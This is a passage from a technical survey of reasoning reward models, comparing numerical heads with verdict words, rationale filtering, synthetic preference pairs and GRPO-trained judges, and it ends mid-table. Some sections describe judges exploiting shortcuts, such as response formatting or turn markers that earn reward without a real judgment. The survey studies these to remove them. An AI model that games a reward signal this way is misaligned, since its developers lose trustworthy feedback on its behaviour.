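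Averaging over 32 critiques raised the overall RewardBench score to 88.5% for CLoud and 91.0% for the ranked version of Critic-RM. Reasoning and safety improved, while the two chat sections barely changed or got slightly worse. On a separate test of everyday abilities such as coding and tool use, the ranked version averaged 74.7%, CLoud 72.0% and the scalar model 70.1%. These results all come from one starting model, now obsolete, so it is unclear how well the filtering works with a model that is worse at writing critiques.

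### Choosing between a head and a verdict word

A numerical head can return any number. The probability of "Yes" is also continuous, but it tends to sit near 0 or 1 once the model has written a rationale, which leaves less room to rank several good responses. Written scores are coarser still, and the usual next-word loss ignores numerical distance. If the right score is 5, the loss doesn't penalize a 9 more than a 4. *TRACT* (2025) combines written reasoning with regression-aware training, which accounts for that distance, so a text-only judge can recover some of the head's precision.

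Ties are a serious problem only when a model writes its score as text. When Ye and colleagues asked Command R+ to score responses from 0 to 10, it got 6.7% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, in many cases because it gave both responses the same number. Writing a critique first spread the scores out and raised this to 36.9%. A numerical head on the Command 35B base model reached 81.4% when it read critiques from the same Command R+. However, the head had also trained on 5,000 preference pairs, and it reached 71.8% without any critiques. A head almost never produces an exact tie, and it can't learn to produce one because, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the Bradley-Terry model can't express that two responses are equally good.

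Both designs give reinforcement learning one number per response. The probability of "Yes" always lies between 0 and 1, whereas the head's scores have an arbitrary zero point. GRPO removes this offset by subtracting the group's average score, and developers using other algorithms can subtract a running mean. The verdict word is easier to run because it works with any software that returns token probabilities, while the hybrid needs access to the model's internals to attach and read a second head.

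The verdict word also makes it easier to train the reasoning by reinforcement learning. CLoud and Critic-RM learn to write critiques by imitation, and neither directly rewards a critique for leading to the right score. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) applies the Bradley-Terry model to a verdict word that follows sampled reasoning and uses GRPO to reinforce reasoning that leads to the right preference. With this method, a model can learn from preference pairs without a numerical head.

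Other recent designs have also dropped the numerical head. Wu describes DeepSeek-GRM, which writes its own principles for judging a response and supports several scoring formats. The critiques in *EnGRICH* (2026) end in a choice between responses A and B. The hybrid did spread, however, to models that handle images and video. *MM-RLHF* (2025), for example, trains its scoring head on supplied critiques.

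The last difference is whether the score has to follow from the critique. In a hybrid it doesn't, because the head reads the response as well and L_pref only rewards it for putting the pair in the right order. One of the examples that Ankner and colleagues print shows what can happen. The question asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal, so

x = 2/x − 1, which gives x² + x − 2 = 0, and so x = 1 or x = −2

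The correct answer is −2, but the rejected response makes a sign error and gives −1. The 70B model's critique marks −1 as correct and does not identify the error. The head still scores the better response higher, at 0.0193 versus 0.0046, but this gap gives it only a 50.4% chance of being preferred.

The critique does object to the text "# Answer" at the end of the rejected response. Yu and colleagues found that all the rejected responses to RewardBench's maths problems end this way, while the chosen responses, which humans wrote, mark the answer differently. When they gave both the same format, their scalar model's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 76.9%, and the accuracy of Critic-RM with summarised critiques fell from 83.7% to 83.0%. The CLoud head may therefore have ranked the two responses correctly because of their formatting.

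There is good evidence that the head generally uses the critiques. Training it on supplied critiques instead of self-written ones lowered the 8B model's accuracy by 5.60 points, whereas the change should have made little difference if the head ignored them. Measuring how much a particular score depends on the critique requires changing the critique while keeping the response fixed. A verdict word can also disagree with the rationale before it, but this seems less likely than a score disagreeing with its critique, because the same layer generates both the rationale and the verdict and was trained on text in which conclusions usually follow from the argument. An advantage of the head's independence is that it can learn to discount critiques that are often wrong.

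## Obtaining rationales to train on

Preference datasets usually record which of two responses won, but not why. A developer who wants a reward model to reason before its verdict must get the reasons elsewhere. One option is distillation, which RM-R1, a reasoning reward model, uses in the first stage of its training. The reward model can also write its own rationales, which are checked using the known winners, or a second model can write arguments for the labels. The most expensive option is to have people write the critiques.

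### Keeping rationales with the right verdict

Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, adapted the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. Their judge was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and each round of the loop has three steps:

1. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes a rationale and picks one response.
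2. A program keeps the rationale if the pick matches the label.
3. The judge trains on the kept rationales by next-word prediction, and the new judge starts the next round.

This requires only compute, since the labels already exist. But it did not improve accuracy on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 61,000 comparisons on general instructions. The trained judge scored 67.4%, compared with 67.75% for the same model with only a prompt.

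The filter is probably part of the problem. Take a judge that is right 60% of the time, and assume that each rationale either finds the real reason, which always leads to the right verdict, or amounts to a coin flip. If k is the share that finds the real reason, then

k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.6, so k = 0.2

Suppose a judge finds the real reason in 200 of 1,000 rationales and guesses between two responses in the other 800, getting 400 of those right. Filtering for correct verdicts keeps 600 rationales, two thirds of which are right for a bad reason. For a judge with accuracy a, the share of kept rationales with bad reasons is (1 − a)/a, which falls to 11% at 90% accuracy. With four options instead of two, the share would be 22% for a judge with 60% accuracy, because lucky guesses are rarer. Real judges don't guess at random. If longer responses usually win in a dataset, "this one is longer" gives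 the right verdict more than half the time, and even more bad rationales pass the filter.

The second version of the loop also uses the rationales that the filter throws away. It pairs a rationale r₊ that led to the right verdict v₊ with a rationale r₋ that led to the wrong verdict v₋ for the same two responses, and trains on the pair with DPO:

−log σ(β log[π(r₊, v₊)/π_ref(r₊, v₊)] − β log[π(r₋, v₋)/π_ref(r₋, v₋)])

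Here π is the probability under the judge being trained, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and β controls how close the judge stays to that copy. This version scored 73.9% on UltraFeedback, about the same as a scalar model trained on the same pairs. On UltraInteract, a dataset of maths, code and logic, it scored 90.2%, up from 68.8% before training.

The example suggests why DPO helps. Imitation makes all 600 kept rationales more likely, including the 400 lucky guesses. DPO also makes the 400 unlucky guesses less likely, so it does little to reinforce guessing overall, but it still reinforces the real reasons because it never penalizes them.

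*EnGRICH* runs one round of the same procedure as a baseline, with eight rationales per pair. This baseline raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks from 62.9% to 65.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 63.1% to 66.9% for Gemma 3 12B. But for Qwen, only about 25,000 of the 60,000 training pairs produced both a usable right verdict and a usable wrong one. In either version of the loop, the judge learns nothing from the pairs it most needs to learn from, which are those it always gets wrong.

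STaR's original remedy is to reveal the right answer and ask for a rationale that leads to it. Mahan and colleagues tried this too. The resulting judge matched the DPO version on data like its training set, but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. They suspect that the rationales were too unlike what the judge would write by itself. (The reference solutions that Zhang and colleagues gave their grader are a better hint, because they help locate the error, while a preference label gives only the winner.)

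The source of the first batch of rationales also matters. In the next table, the judge is always Llama 3.1 8B. It learns by imitation and writes its own rationales after the first round.

| First rationales from | UltraFeedback, rounds 1 to 3 | RewardBench, rounds 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6%, 67.7%, 67.4% | 77.3%, 77.6%, 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.5%, 70.1%, 69.6% | 77.1%, 68.8%, 63.4% |
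| GPT-4 | 62.9%, 68.6%, 71.7% | 69.6%, 75.6%, 78.3% |

The judge first trained on GPT-4's rationales scored lowest at the start and highest at the end, while the one first trained on the 70B model's rationales declined steeply on RewardBench. A judge trained on GPT-4's rationales throughout got only 62.6% and 70.5%. I would not read much into the exact order, but a stronger teacher clearly does not reliably produce a better judge unless the judge also trains on its own text. CLoud's step of replacing the supplied critiques with self-written ones also suggests this.

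### Checking every step

Khalifa and colleagues used a stricter filter for ThinkPRM, their step-by-step verifier for maths. They prompted QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model, to check solutions from PRM800K, a dataset in which people marked individual steps as right or wrong. They kept a rationale only if it matched the human label on every step, followed the required format and was not too long. A lucky guess is much less likely to pass this filter because it checks several verdicts at once. They stopped at 1,000 rationales, which used about 8,000 step labels.

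That is an average of eight steps per rationale. A guess that marks each of eight steps at random passes once in 256 attempts, so only about 3 of the 800 guesses in the earlier example would pass, alongside the 200 good rationales. This estimate is too optimistic because most steps in most solutions are right, and a rationale that marks every step correct passes whenever the solution contains no errors. Khalifa and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that spurious rationales may remain.

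Training the 32B model took only 4.5 hours on a single A100 GPU. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a judge can find the first wrong step, ThinkPRM beat a scalar model trained on all 712,000 step labels by up to 8 points of F1, a combined accuracy score.

Training on the 1,000 rationales partly taught the models to complete the check. With only a prompt, the reasoning models often looped, ran out of space or solved the problem themselves instead of checking the solution. Changing a few words of the instruction could shift F1 by 3 to 4 points. Fine-tuning raised the 1.5B model's F1 by more than 70 points, probably in large part because a program could now read its verdicts.

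Step labels are the hardest part to obtain, and few fields outside maths have them. A developer can estimate them by sampling many continuations from each step and counting how often they reach the right answer, but this takes a lot of compute. *ScalePRM* (2025) aims to train step-by-step verifiers without ground truth by using more compute for verification.

### Building pairs with a known loser

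A developer who has prompts but no labels can manufacture a bad response. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) had a model answer a user's request, then write a similar but different request and answer that one well. The second answer is fluent and detailed, but it answers the wrong question. In a made-up example, the user asks how to freeze fresh bread and the second answer carefully explains how to thaw it.

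Self-Taught Evaluators built response pairs from 20,582 reasoning prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. A judge model wrote 15 judgments per pair, and one correct judgment, chosen at random, went into the training set. The judge was a Mixtral model in the first round and the latest trained version of Llama 3 70B Instruct in later rounds. Each round trained the original Llama model afresh on these judgments.

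The table compares this with the same recipe applied to HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human-labelled examples. MT-Bench measures agreement with human judgments of chat responses.

| Training data | RewardBench | Hard chat | Reasoning | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 58.9% | 78.5% | 77.8% |
| Synthetic pairs, round 1 | 83.9% | 69.0% | 82.6% | 79.0% |
| Synthetic pairs, round 5 | 88.3% | 84.2% | 81.0% | 78.9% |
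| Human labels, round 1 | 85.6% | 70.0% | 86.7% | – |
| Human labels, round 4 | 87.0% | 77.2% | 85.1% | – |

The overall RewardBench result is impressive for a judge trained without human preferences. But most of the gain came from hard chat and from safety, which rose from 69.2% to 91.5%. Reasoning improved by only 2.5 points, and agreement with people on MT-Bench barely changed. I think this reflects how the pairs are made. They teach the judge to notice when a response answers a different question, which is a useful skill, but a different one from finding a mistake in a proof or choosing between two decent answers. Developers can vary the defect. For example, training on pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems gave 83.0% on reasoning after one round, but hard chat stayed at 58.8%.

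The label can also be wrong if the altered request is so close to the original that its answer also works for the original. The filter on rationales is very weak because the judge gets 15 attempts. A judge that guesses at random would fail all 15 only about once in 33,000 cases, so the filter mainly discards pairs on which the judge is consistently wrong.

Wang and colleagues also warn that the method needs a starting model that already makes reasonable judgments, and they did not test smaller models. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) applies the idea to models that read images. It inserts errors into open-ended answers and uses majority voting to decide which answer to a closed question is right.

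### Writing arguments for a million labels

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *GRAM-R²*, handed the job of explaining to a separate "preference-proving" model with 14 billion parameters. It reads the prompt, both responses and the label, and writes an argument for the labelled winner. They trained it on HelpSteer3, a dataset of 40,500 comparisons with feedback written by people, and then used it as follows:

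1. The proving model writes several rationales for each of 1 million labelled pairs, and a scoring rule selects among them.
2. The reward model, a Llama model with 8 or 3 billion parameters, trains on the result.
3. The reward model judges 500,000 unlabelled pairs several times each. The majority verdict becomes the label, unless the model's confidence is too low.
4. The proving model explains these new labels, a program removes malformed rationales, and the reward model trains again on everything so far.

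Steps 3 and 4 run three times with fresh data, and the reward model finally trains on HelpSteer3 itself. The scoring rule in step 1 favours rationales that are specific to the pair. For a rationale z, a pair s and a label l, it is

score = −log p(z | s, l) / log p(z)

For example, a detailed rationale with a log-probability of −40 given the pair and −100 without it scores −0.40. Generic praise with log-probabilities of −30 and −33 scores lower, at −0.91, even though it is more probable in both cases.

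This procedure does not check whether a rationale is true. If the reward model confidently picks the wrong response in step 3, the proving model writes a rationale for that response, and the next reward model is trained on both the rationale and the mistake. If 10% of the labels in a batch were wrong, the batch would contain 50,000 well-written rationales for the worse response. Majority voting removes unstable labels, but it does not remove a consistent bias.

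The 8B model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench with one rationale, compared with 76.0% for a scalar model and 79.2% for a plain generative one, both trained on the same labelled pairs. Voting over 16 rationales raised its score to 86.1%, which matches the gains of 10.1 and 6.9 points given in the paper's introduction. The gains come from the rationales and the extra unlabelled data together. The first 1.5 million examples, a million of them labelled, raised accuracy more than the later unlabelled batches did.

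Builders should test the released model before relying on these figures. *EnGRICH* reports 64.2% on RM-Bench for the 3B version, while Wang and colleagues report 83.8%, and neither paper explains the gap. A general difference in scoring seems unlikely to be the cause, because the two papers nearly agree on the 14B version of RM-R1 (81.1% and 81.5%). A mismatch in the prompt or output format is one possible cause.

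### Learning from human critiques

Human critiques are the most direct source of reasons, but people have to read both responses closely and write down why they preferred one. Training models to copy these critiques is a poor use of them. When *EnGRICH* fine-tuned models on 12,000 critiques from HelpSteer3, average accuracy over the seven benchmarks fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for Gemma 3 12B. Both models were more accurate with the DPO baseline, which used no human critiques.

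The paper's own method, from October 2026, uses the critiques to learn what a good rationale should mention. A stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, first turns each human critique into a short list of key points, such as "Response B gets the multiplication wrong". One helper model learns to write such lists for new pairs, and another learns to mark each point as matched, missing or incorrect in the judge's rationale. With m matched, u missing and e incorrect points, the rationale's quality is

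q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

The judge then trains by reinforcement learning, with a reward of −1 for a malformed output, 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + 0.5q for a right one. A right verdict whose rationale has three matched points, one missing and one incorrect has q = 6/9 and receives 1.33. A correct guess that matches none of the points receives only 1. A wrong verdict receives 0 however well argued, so the judge has no incentive to write good critiques at the expense of accuracy.

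If all eight sampled verdicts for a pair are wrong, the judge revises one of its rationales using the key points and their marks, but not the label. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the failed attempt. This provides training data for hard pairs that STaR has to skip.

The helpers also work on pairs without human critiques, so 12,000 critiques could guide training on 60,000 pairs. Average accuracy reached 69.2% for Qwen and 70.3% for Gemma, about 3 points above reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format and the verdict. Training takes more computation, with up to 32 checks of rationales against lists of key points for each pair, plus one more when a revision succeeds, but the helpers aren't used after training.

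The rationales improved as well. Among Gemma's correct verdicts on HelpSteer3, 17.1% had an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% when the reward left out q. For Qwen, the shares were 28.1% and 34.2%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing each critique's core arguments with those in the human critique, so a sound argument that the human annotator didn't think of could count as unreliable.

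## Reinforcement learning on correct judgments

*EnGRICH* rewards both a correct verdict and good reasons. Rewarding the verdict alone is simpler and needs only an ordinary preference dataset, whose labels give the correct verdicts. In April and May 2025, five research groups published reasoning reward models trained this way.

### Rewarding a group of judgments

Training repeats four steps:

1. The reward model reads a prompt and two responses with a known winner.
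2. It writes several rationales, each ending in a verdict.
3. A program compares each verdict with the label and gives, for example, +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.
4. GRPO updates the model using these rewards.

Here the reward model is itself the model in training, as the policy is in RLHF. The goal is to maximise

E[R] − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E[R] is the average reward, and D_KL measures how far the reward model has drifted from its frozen reference copy. The symbols π, π_ref and β have the same roles as in DPO.

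GRPO usually divides each output's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. The result is called the advantage:

A = (reward − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model judges one pair eight times and gets six verdicts right. Then

mean = (6 × 1 + 2 × (−1)) / 8 = 0.5

standard deviation = √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.866

A for a right verdict = (1 − 0.5) / 0.866 = 0.577

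A for a wrong verdict = (−1 − 0.5) / 0.866 = −1.732

Each wrong output counts three times as much as each right one, because this group has three times as many right outputs as wrong ones. Rewards of 1 and 0 would produce the same advantages.

Every word of an output gets the same advantage, so a lucky guess receives full reward, just as it passes STaR's filter. But training still discourages guessing on this pair, because a coin flip averages a reward of 0, below the mean of 0.5.

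Unanimous groups, which provide no training signal, become more common as the judge improves. A model that is right 75% of the time on a pair gets all eight verdicts right about 10% of the time. At 95% accuracy, that happens 66% of the time. A developer therefore needs a good supply of hard pairs.

### RM-R1: distillation, then reinforcement learning

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RM-R1*, trained on about 72,000 preference pairs from chat, safety, maths and code. They used roughly 8,700 pairs for distillation and the rest for reinforcement learning:

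1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes a rationale and a verdict for each of the 8,700 pairs. About a quarter of these are wrong, mostly on harder chat prompts.
2. For the wrong ones, OpenAI's o3 reads the failed rationale and the right answer, and writes a corrected rationale.
3. A Qwen2.5 Instruct model with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters learns to imitate the rationales.
4. The model judges each remaining pair seven times, and GRPO trains it with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 otherwise.

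Step 2 reveals the answer, as STaR's hints do. Mahan and colleagues found that a judge trained on hinted rationales transferred poorly. But in RM-R1, only a quarter of the distilled rationales depend on a hint, and the model then learns from its own rationales.

The prompt tells the model to classify each request as chat or reasoning. For chat, which includes safety, the model writes a rubric for that question, weights each criterion, justifies the weights and then compares the responses. For reasoning, which includes maths and code, it solves the problem itself and then checks both responses against its solution.

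One of the paper's examples is a question about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. RM-R1 weights accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It then rejects the response that includes vision loss and "painful red or yellow skin lesions", on the grounds that these are not typical of the disease. A version trained without distillation chooses that response for being comprehensive and well organised.

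Clean data is essential when only the verdict is rewarded. Chen and colleagues found that in about 30% of the Skywork preference dataset, the rejected responses contained a marker that opens a conversation turn, while the chosen ones did not. A judge could have earned full reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, so they removed the pairs.

The next table gives average accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The models in the last column start from Qwen models that DeepSeek had already trained on 800,000 examples from its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. Chen and colleagues skipped their own distillation stage for these models and began with reinforcement learning.

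| Size | From Qwen2.5 Instruct | From DeepSeek's distilled Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 73.9% | 69.2% |
| 14B | 77.8% | 79.6% |
| 32B | 81.2% | 81.5% |

The best scalar model in the comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, averaged 78.8%, and GPT-4o averaged 77.7%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 4.9%" is relative. In percentage points, the best RM-R1 model leads GPT-4o by 3.8 and the scalar model by 2.7. Both 7B versions lost to an 8B scalar model from Skywork, which averaged 77.5%, so this recipe seems to need a fairly large model. (The averages also hide large differences between domains.)

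Chen and colleagues then added the ingredients one at a time to the 32B Qwen model and measured accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training | RewardBench | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 85.8% | – |
| Reinforcement learning with a plain prompt | 89.5% | +3.7 |
| Adding rubrics | 90.1% | +0.6 |
| Adding the sorting into chat and reasoning | 90.8% | +0.7 |
| Adding distillation first (RM-R1) | 91.4% | +0.6 |

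They conclude that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but it supplied two thirds of the total gain. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary chat from 92.3% to 95.3% but lowered it on reasoning from 96.3% to 95.2%.

RewardBench is also a poor place to look for the benefit of reasoning, as a second experiment with the same 32B model makes clear. Some versions learned to output the verdict directly, without a rationale:

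| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9% | 75.4% | 65.9% | 77.4% |
| Distillation, then verdicts only | 91.2% | 76.7% | 65.4% | 77.8% |
| Distillation only, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0% | 76.3% | 72.0% | 79.2% |
| Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 91.4% | 79.1% | 73.0% | 81.2% |

The full recipe beats training on bare verdicts by half a point on RewardBench and 7.1 points on RMB. Distilling rationales for 9,000 pairs also did better on average than training on bare verdicts for eight times as many. Reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs added another 2 points.

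Distillation also made training steadier. When the 14B model started reinforcement learning without it, its outputs grew longer as it learned to reason, but its reward dropped sharply near the end. With distillation, the reward rose smoothly.

### Starting without supplied rationales

In *Reward Reasoning Model*, Guo, Chi and colleagues (2025) trained their model, RRM, without supplying any rationales. It learned from about 420,000 preference pairs with the same rewards of +1 and −1. They describe its reasoning as "self-evolved", which is true of its judging, but they started from the same DeepSeek-distilled models as half of the RM-R1 family, and those models could already reason at length.

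The paper's control, DirectJudge, has the same starting model and training data as RRM but gives its verdict immediately. At 32 billion parameters, RRM scored 91.2% on RewardBench and DirectJudge scored 90.4%. On PandaLM's human-labelled comparisons, RRM agreed with people 78.8% of the time and DirectJudge 76.7%. At 7 billion parameters, RRM led by 2.0 points on RewardBench and 2.6 on PandaLM. These gains are modest, and RewardBench again shows little difference at the larger size.

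*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from ordinary Llama models, without distillation or earlier training in long reasoning. The aim was to use one recipe for prompts with and without a checkable answer. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response is a solution with the wrong final answer. For 17,000 chat requests, it is a response to an altered version of the request, a method taken from *Self-Taught Evaluators*. In both cases, the judge has to pick the better response, and a program can check its choice.

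An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with two rounds of DPO, so J1 and EvalPlanner offer a fairly clean comparison of reinforcement learning on fresh rationales with DPO on stored ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations) benchmark, which has one part with human preferences and another with checkable answers. On PPE, J1 scored 59.8% to EvalPlanner's 54.1% at 8 billion parameters, and 69.6% to 67.9% at 70 billion. On RewardBench, the larger EvalPlanner was slightly ahead, with 93.8% to 93.3%.

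A 70B model trained for general reasoning judged less accurately than a model of the same size trained on judgments. DeepSeek's distilled 70B Llama, used as a judge without further training, scored 86.9% on RewardBench and 46.0% on JudgeBench, while the 70B J1 scored 93.3% and 60.0%. The full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored higher than J1 on JudgeBench, at 68.9%.

*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces distilled rationales with a method that needs far fewer resources. It starts with Qwen3 models, which can already reason, and 20,000 preference pairs. In the first stage, the model learns to name the better response, A or B, as its first token, without a rationale. The second stage appends the word "tie" to the prompt as a signal to reason first, and trains the rationales with GRPO. The finished model, F/S-RM, can judge with or without a rationale.

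| Training of the reasoning mode | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reinforcement learning only | 89.8% | 85.0% | 55.1% |
| 4B, both stages | 90.5% | 84.5% | 69.4% |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 87.6% | 83.4% | 70.7% |
| 8B, both stages | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% |

Without the first stage, the 4B model often failed to reach a definite verdict on JudgeBench, which explains its low score there. The 8B model improved on all three benchmarks. But without the first stage it did worse than the 4B model on two of them, which suggests that reinforcement learning alone gives rather erratic results at these sizes.

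Whether to train on written rationales first depends mainly on the starting model. An ordinary instruction-following model benefits from a few thousand good ones, especially if the judge has to cover everyday requests like those in RMB. A model that already reasons can probably do without them, but a short first stage on verdicts alone takes little compute and may prevent a failed run.

### Scoring many responses

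RRM compares only two responses at a time, so Guo and colleagues use tournaments to rank larger sets. In a round robin, RRM compares every pair of responses, and the Elo system used in chess turns the wins and losses into ratings. In a knockout, the winner of each comparison advances until one response is left.

For 32 responses, a round robin takes 496 comparisons and a knockout takes 31, in five rounds. The knockout suits best-of-N, which needs only a winner, but a single wrong judgment can eliminate a right response. If exactly one response is right and the judge picks it 90% of the time in each comparison, it has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of winning all five rounds. Having several right responses improves the odds of ending with one, as does voting over rationales within each comparison.

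Guo and colleagues tested how often models pick a correct answer from 32 candidates (best-of-32). The questions came from MATH and from two general-knowledge and science exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. The 32B RRM picked a correct answer 77.4% of the time, or 79.7% with five votes per comparison. GPT-4o was correct 56.0% of the time, and a 27B scalar model from Skywork 55.8%.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSeek-GRM, a DeepSeek model that avoids tournaments by writing a score for each response. The model first writes principles for the prompt, then a critique based on them, and finally the scores, which range from 1 to 10. The researchers call this pointwise because each response gets its own score, although the model reads all the candidates together. It can also score one response alone.

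An early experiment shows why it makes sense to train a model to write good principles. On RewardBench's hard chat section, an untrained Gemma 2 27B scored 59.1% without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with principles that had led GPT-4o to the right judgment.

Liu and colleagues first train the model to imitate its own judgments, keeping only those that match the labels and dropping cases where every attempt is right. For some judgments they reveal the best response in the prompt, but critiques written with this hint sometimes contain shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They then apply reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 if the best response alone gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, including when it ties for first. If there is only one response, its score must match the label to earn +1.

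Their overall score averages RewardBench, RMB and the two parts of PPE. It was 66.1% without either training stage, 68.8% after imitation alone, 68.7% after reinforcement learning alone and 69.9% after both. The two stages gave similar gains on their own, and using both added less than the sum of those gains. Without self-written principles, the fully trained model reached only 67.5%.

Voting also makes the whole-number scores finer-grained. If response A gets 7, 8 and 6 in three samples and response B gets 7, 6 and 7, the first sample is a tie and the third favours B, but A wins 21 to 20 on total score. With 32 samples, a total can take 289 different values, compared with 10 for a single score. The responses are shuffled for each sample, which reduces position bias.

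Some of those samples contain bad principles or careless critiques. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a scalar model, called the meta reward model, to predict from a judgment's principles and critique whether the judgment is right. The vote then counts only the 16 of 32 judgments that this model rates most likely to be right. Plain voting raised the overall score to 71.0%, and voting with the meta reward model raised it to 72.8%. A scalar model trained on the same compatible data scored 68.6%, and CLoud, retrained on that data, scored 68.7%. However, the scalar model scored 66.7% on PPE's checkable answers, above DeepSeek-GRM's best result of 63.2%.

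### Pairwise or pointwise, and the order of the responses

J1 provides the most direct comparison of the two output formats because Whitehouse and colleagues trained both on the same pairs. The pointwise version receives one response at a time and writes a score from 0 to 10. The reward is 1 if the better response in a pair gets the higher score, so no one has to label individual scores.

For the pairwise version, they tried two remedies for position bias. The first puts both orders of every pair into the same training batch. The second, a consistency reward, gives the judge a reward only if it picks the right response in both orders.

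The table gives results on the checkable part of PPE. The first column counts a pairwise judge as right only if it is right in both response orders, and counts a pointwise tie as an error. The second column averages accuracy over the two orders and gives half credit for ties.

| Judge | Strict accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, both orders in training | 39.1% | 58.8% |
| 8B pairwise, consistency reward | 43.9% | 58.3% |
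| 8B pointwise | 53.8% | 58.5% |
| 70B pairwise, both orders in training | 61.2% | 72.6% |
| 70B pointwise | 65.0% | 71.9% |

Averages calculated here from the accuracies and tie rates in Whitehouse and colleagues' paper show that all three 8B judges pick the right response about equally often. Pointwise judging and the consistency reward make verdicts steadier but not more accurate. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge is better because they report the strict figures instead of these averages.

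Consistency still matters, because a policy's reward shouldn't depend on the order of two responses in the judge's prompt. When reinforcement learning requires a score for every response, it is reasonable to use the pointwise format and average several sampled scores to break ties. For choosing between two strong candidates, a pairwise judge run in both orders does about as well but uses twice the compute per comparison.

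### Rewarding more than the verdict

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 Instruct models to score two responses from 1 to 10, using reinforcement learning without distillation. GPT-4 had supplied the scores that served as labels. The reward has four parts:

- **Format:** 1 if the output is well formed, −0.5 if a score is out of range, and −1 for serious format errors.
- **Order:** 2 if the scores put the responses in the right order, and −1.5 otherwise.
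- **Closeness:** 1 if both scores match the labels exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to at most 2.
- **Confidence:** 0.2 if the order is right and the gap between the scores is at least as wide as in the labels.

If the labels are 8 and 5 and the judge writes 9 and 5, it gets 1 + 2 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 3.8. If it writes 5 and 8, it gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

On PandaLM, the 7B JudgeLRM model reached an F1 of 75.05, compared with 67.98 for the same model fine-tuned to imitate the labels. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.48, so JudgeLRM's lead is 2.57 points, slightly less than the 2.79 reported in the abstract. Removing the closeness and confidence rewards lowered JudgeLRM's F1 to 70.36. Adding a reward for rationales longer than 120 tokens also lowered F1, from 75.05 to 71.34, so rewarding length alone seems to hurt performance.

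JudgeLRM did well on PandaLM but not on broader tests. In the RM-R1 comparison, it averaged 64.3% across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, almost 10 points below the 7B RM-R1 trained from Qwen2.5 Instruct. Different training data is one likely reason, since JudgeLRM learned from a single dataset of GPT-4's scores.

RM-R1 and J1 got no clear benefit from format rewards, and DeepSeek-GRM instead relies on a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Format rewards matter more when the required output has an elaborate structure, as in *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

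Their Branch-and-Rethink model, from October 2025, judges in two turns. In the first, it picks a few of nine criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads both responses with those problems in mind and gives its verdict. This is meant to keep the judge from covering everything superficially. On RM-Bench, the model picked an average of 2.5 criteria per pair of responses.

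The reward is 0 for a right verdict, −10 for a wrong one and −100 for a malformed output. The size of the last penalty has a striking effect in GRPO. Suppose a group of eight contains five right verdicts, two wrong ones and one malformed output. The mean is −15, so the advantages are

right: 15 / 32.4 = 0.46

wrong: 5 / 32.4 = 0.15

malformed: −85 / 32.4 = −2.62

Even the wrong verdicts have a positive advantage, so in this group the model learns mainly to follow the format. Once malformed outputs become rare, it learns mainly from the difference between right and wrong verdicts. Jiao and colleagues found that without format checks, the model skipped the reasoning and wrote only the final answer.

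They also tried rewarding scores on a scale from −3 to 3, which gave worse results than a simple right-or-wrong reward. This differs from JudgeLRM's results, perhaps because JudgeLRM had actual scores as labels and gave the largest reward for the right order. A separate reward for the first turn nearly doubled the computation and made training unstable.

Removing the second turn lowered the 14B model's score on RMB by 3.7 points. Replacing it with a generic instruction to reconsider, not tied to the problems from the first turn, lowered scores by up to 2.8 points. Accuracy also fell with three or four turns, and Jiao and colleagues suspect that the model starts to report errors that don't exist when it checks too often.

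### How the recipes compare

For each recipe, the table shows the strongest version with available scores on at least two of the three benchmarks. In these results, F/S-RM always reasons before giving its verdict.

| Model | Starting model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM-7B | Qwen2.5 | 75.2% | 64.7% | 53.1% |
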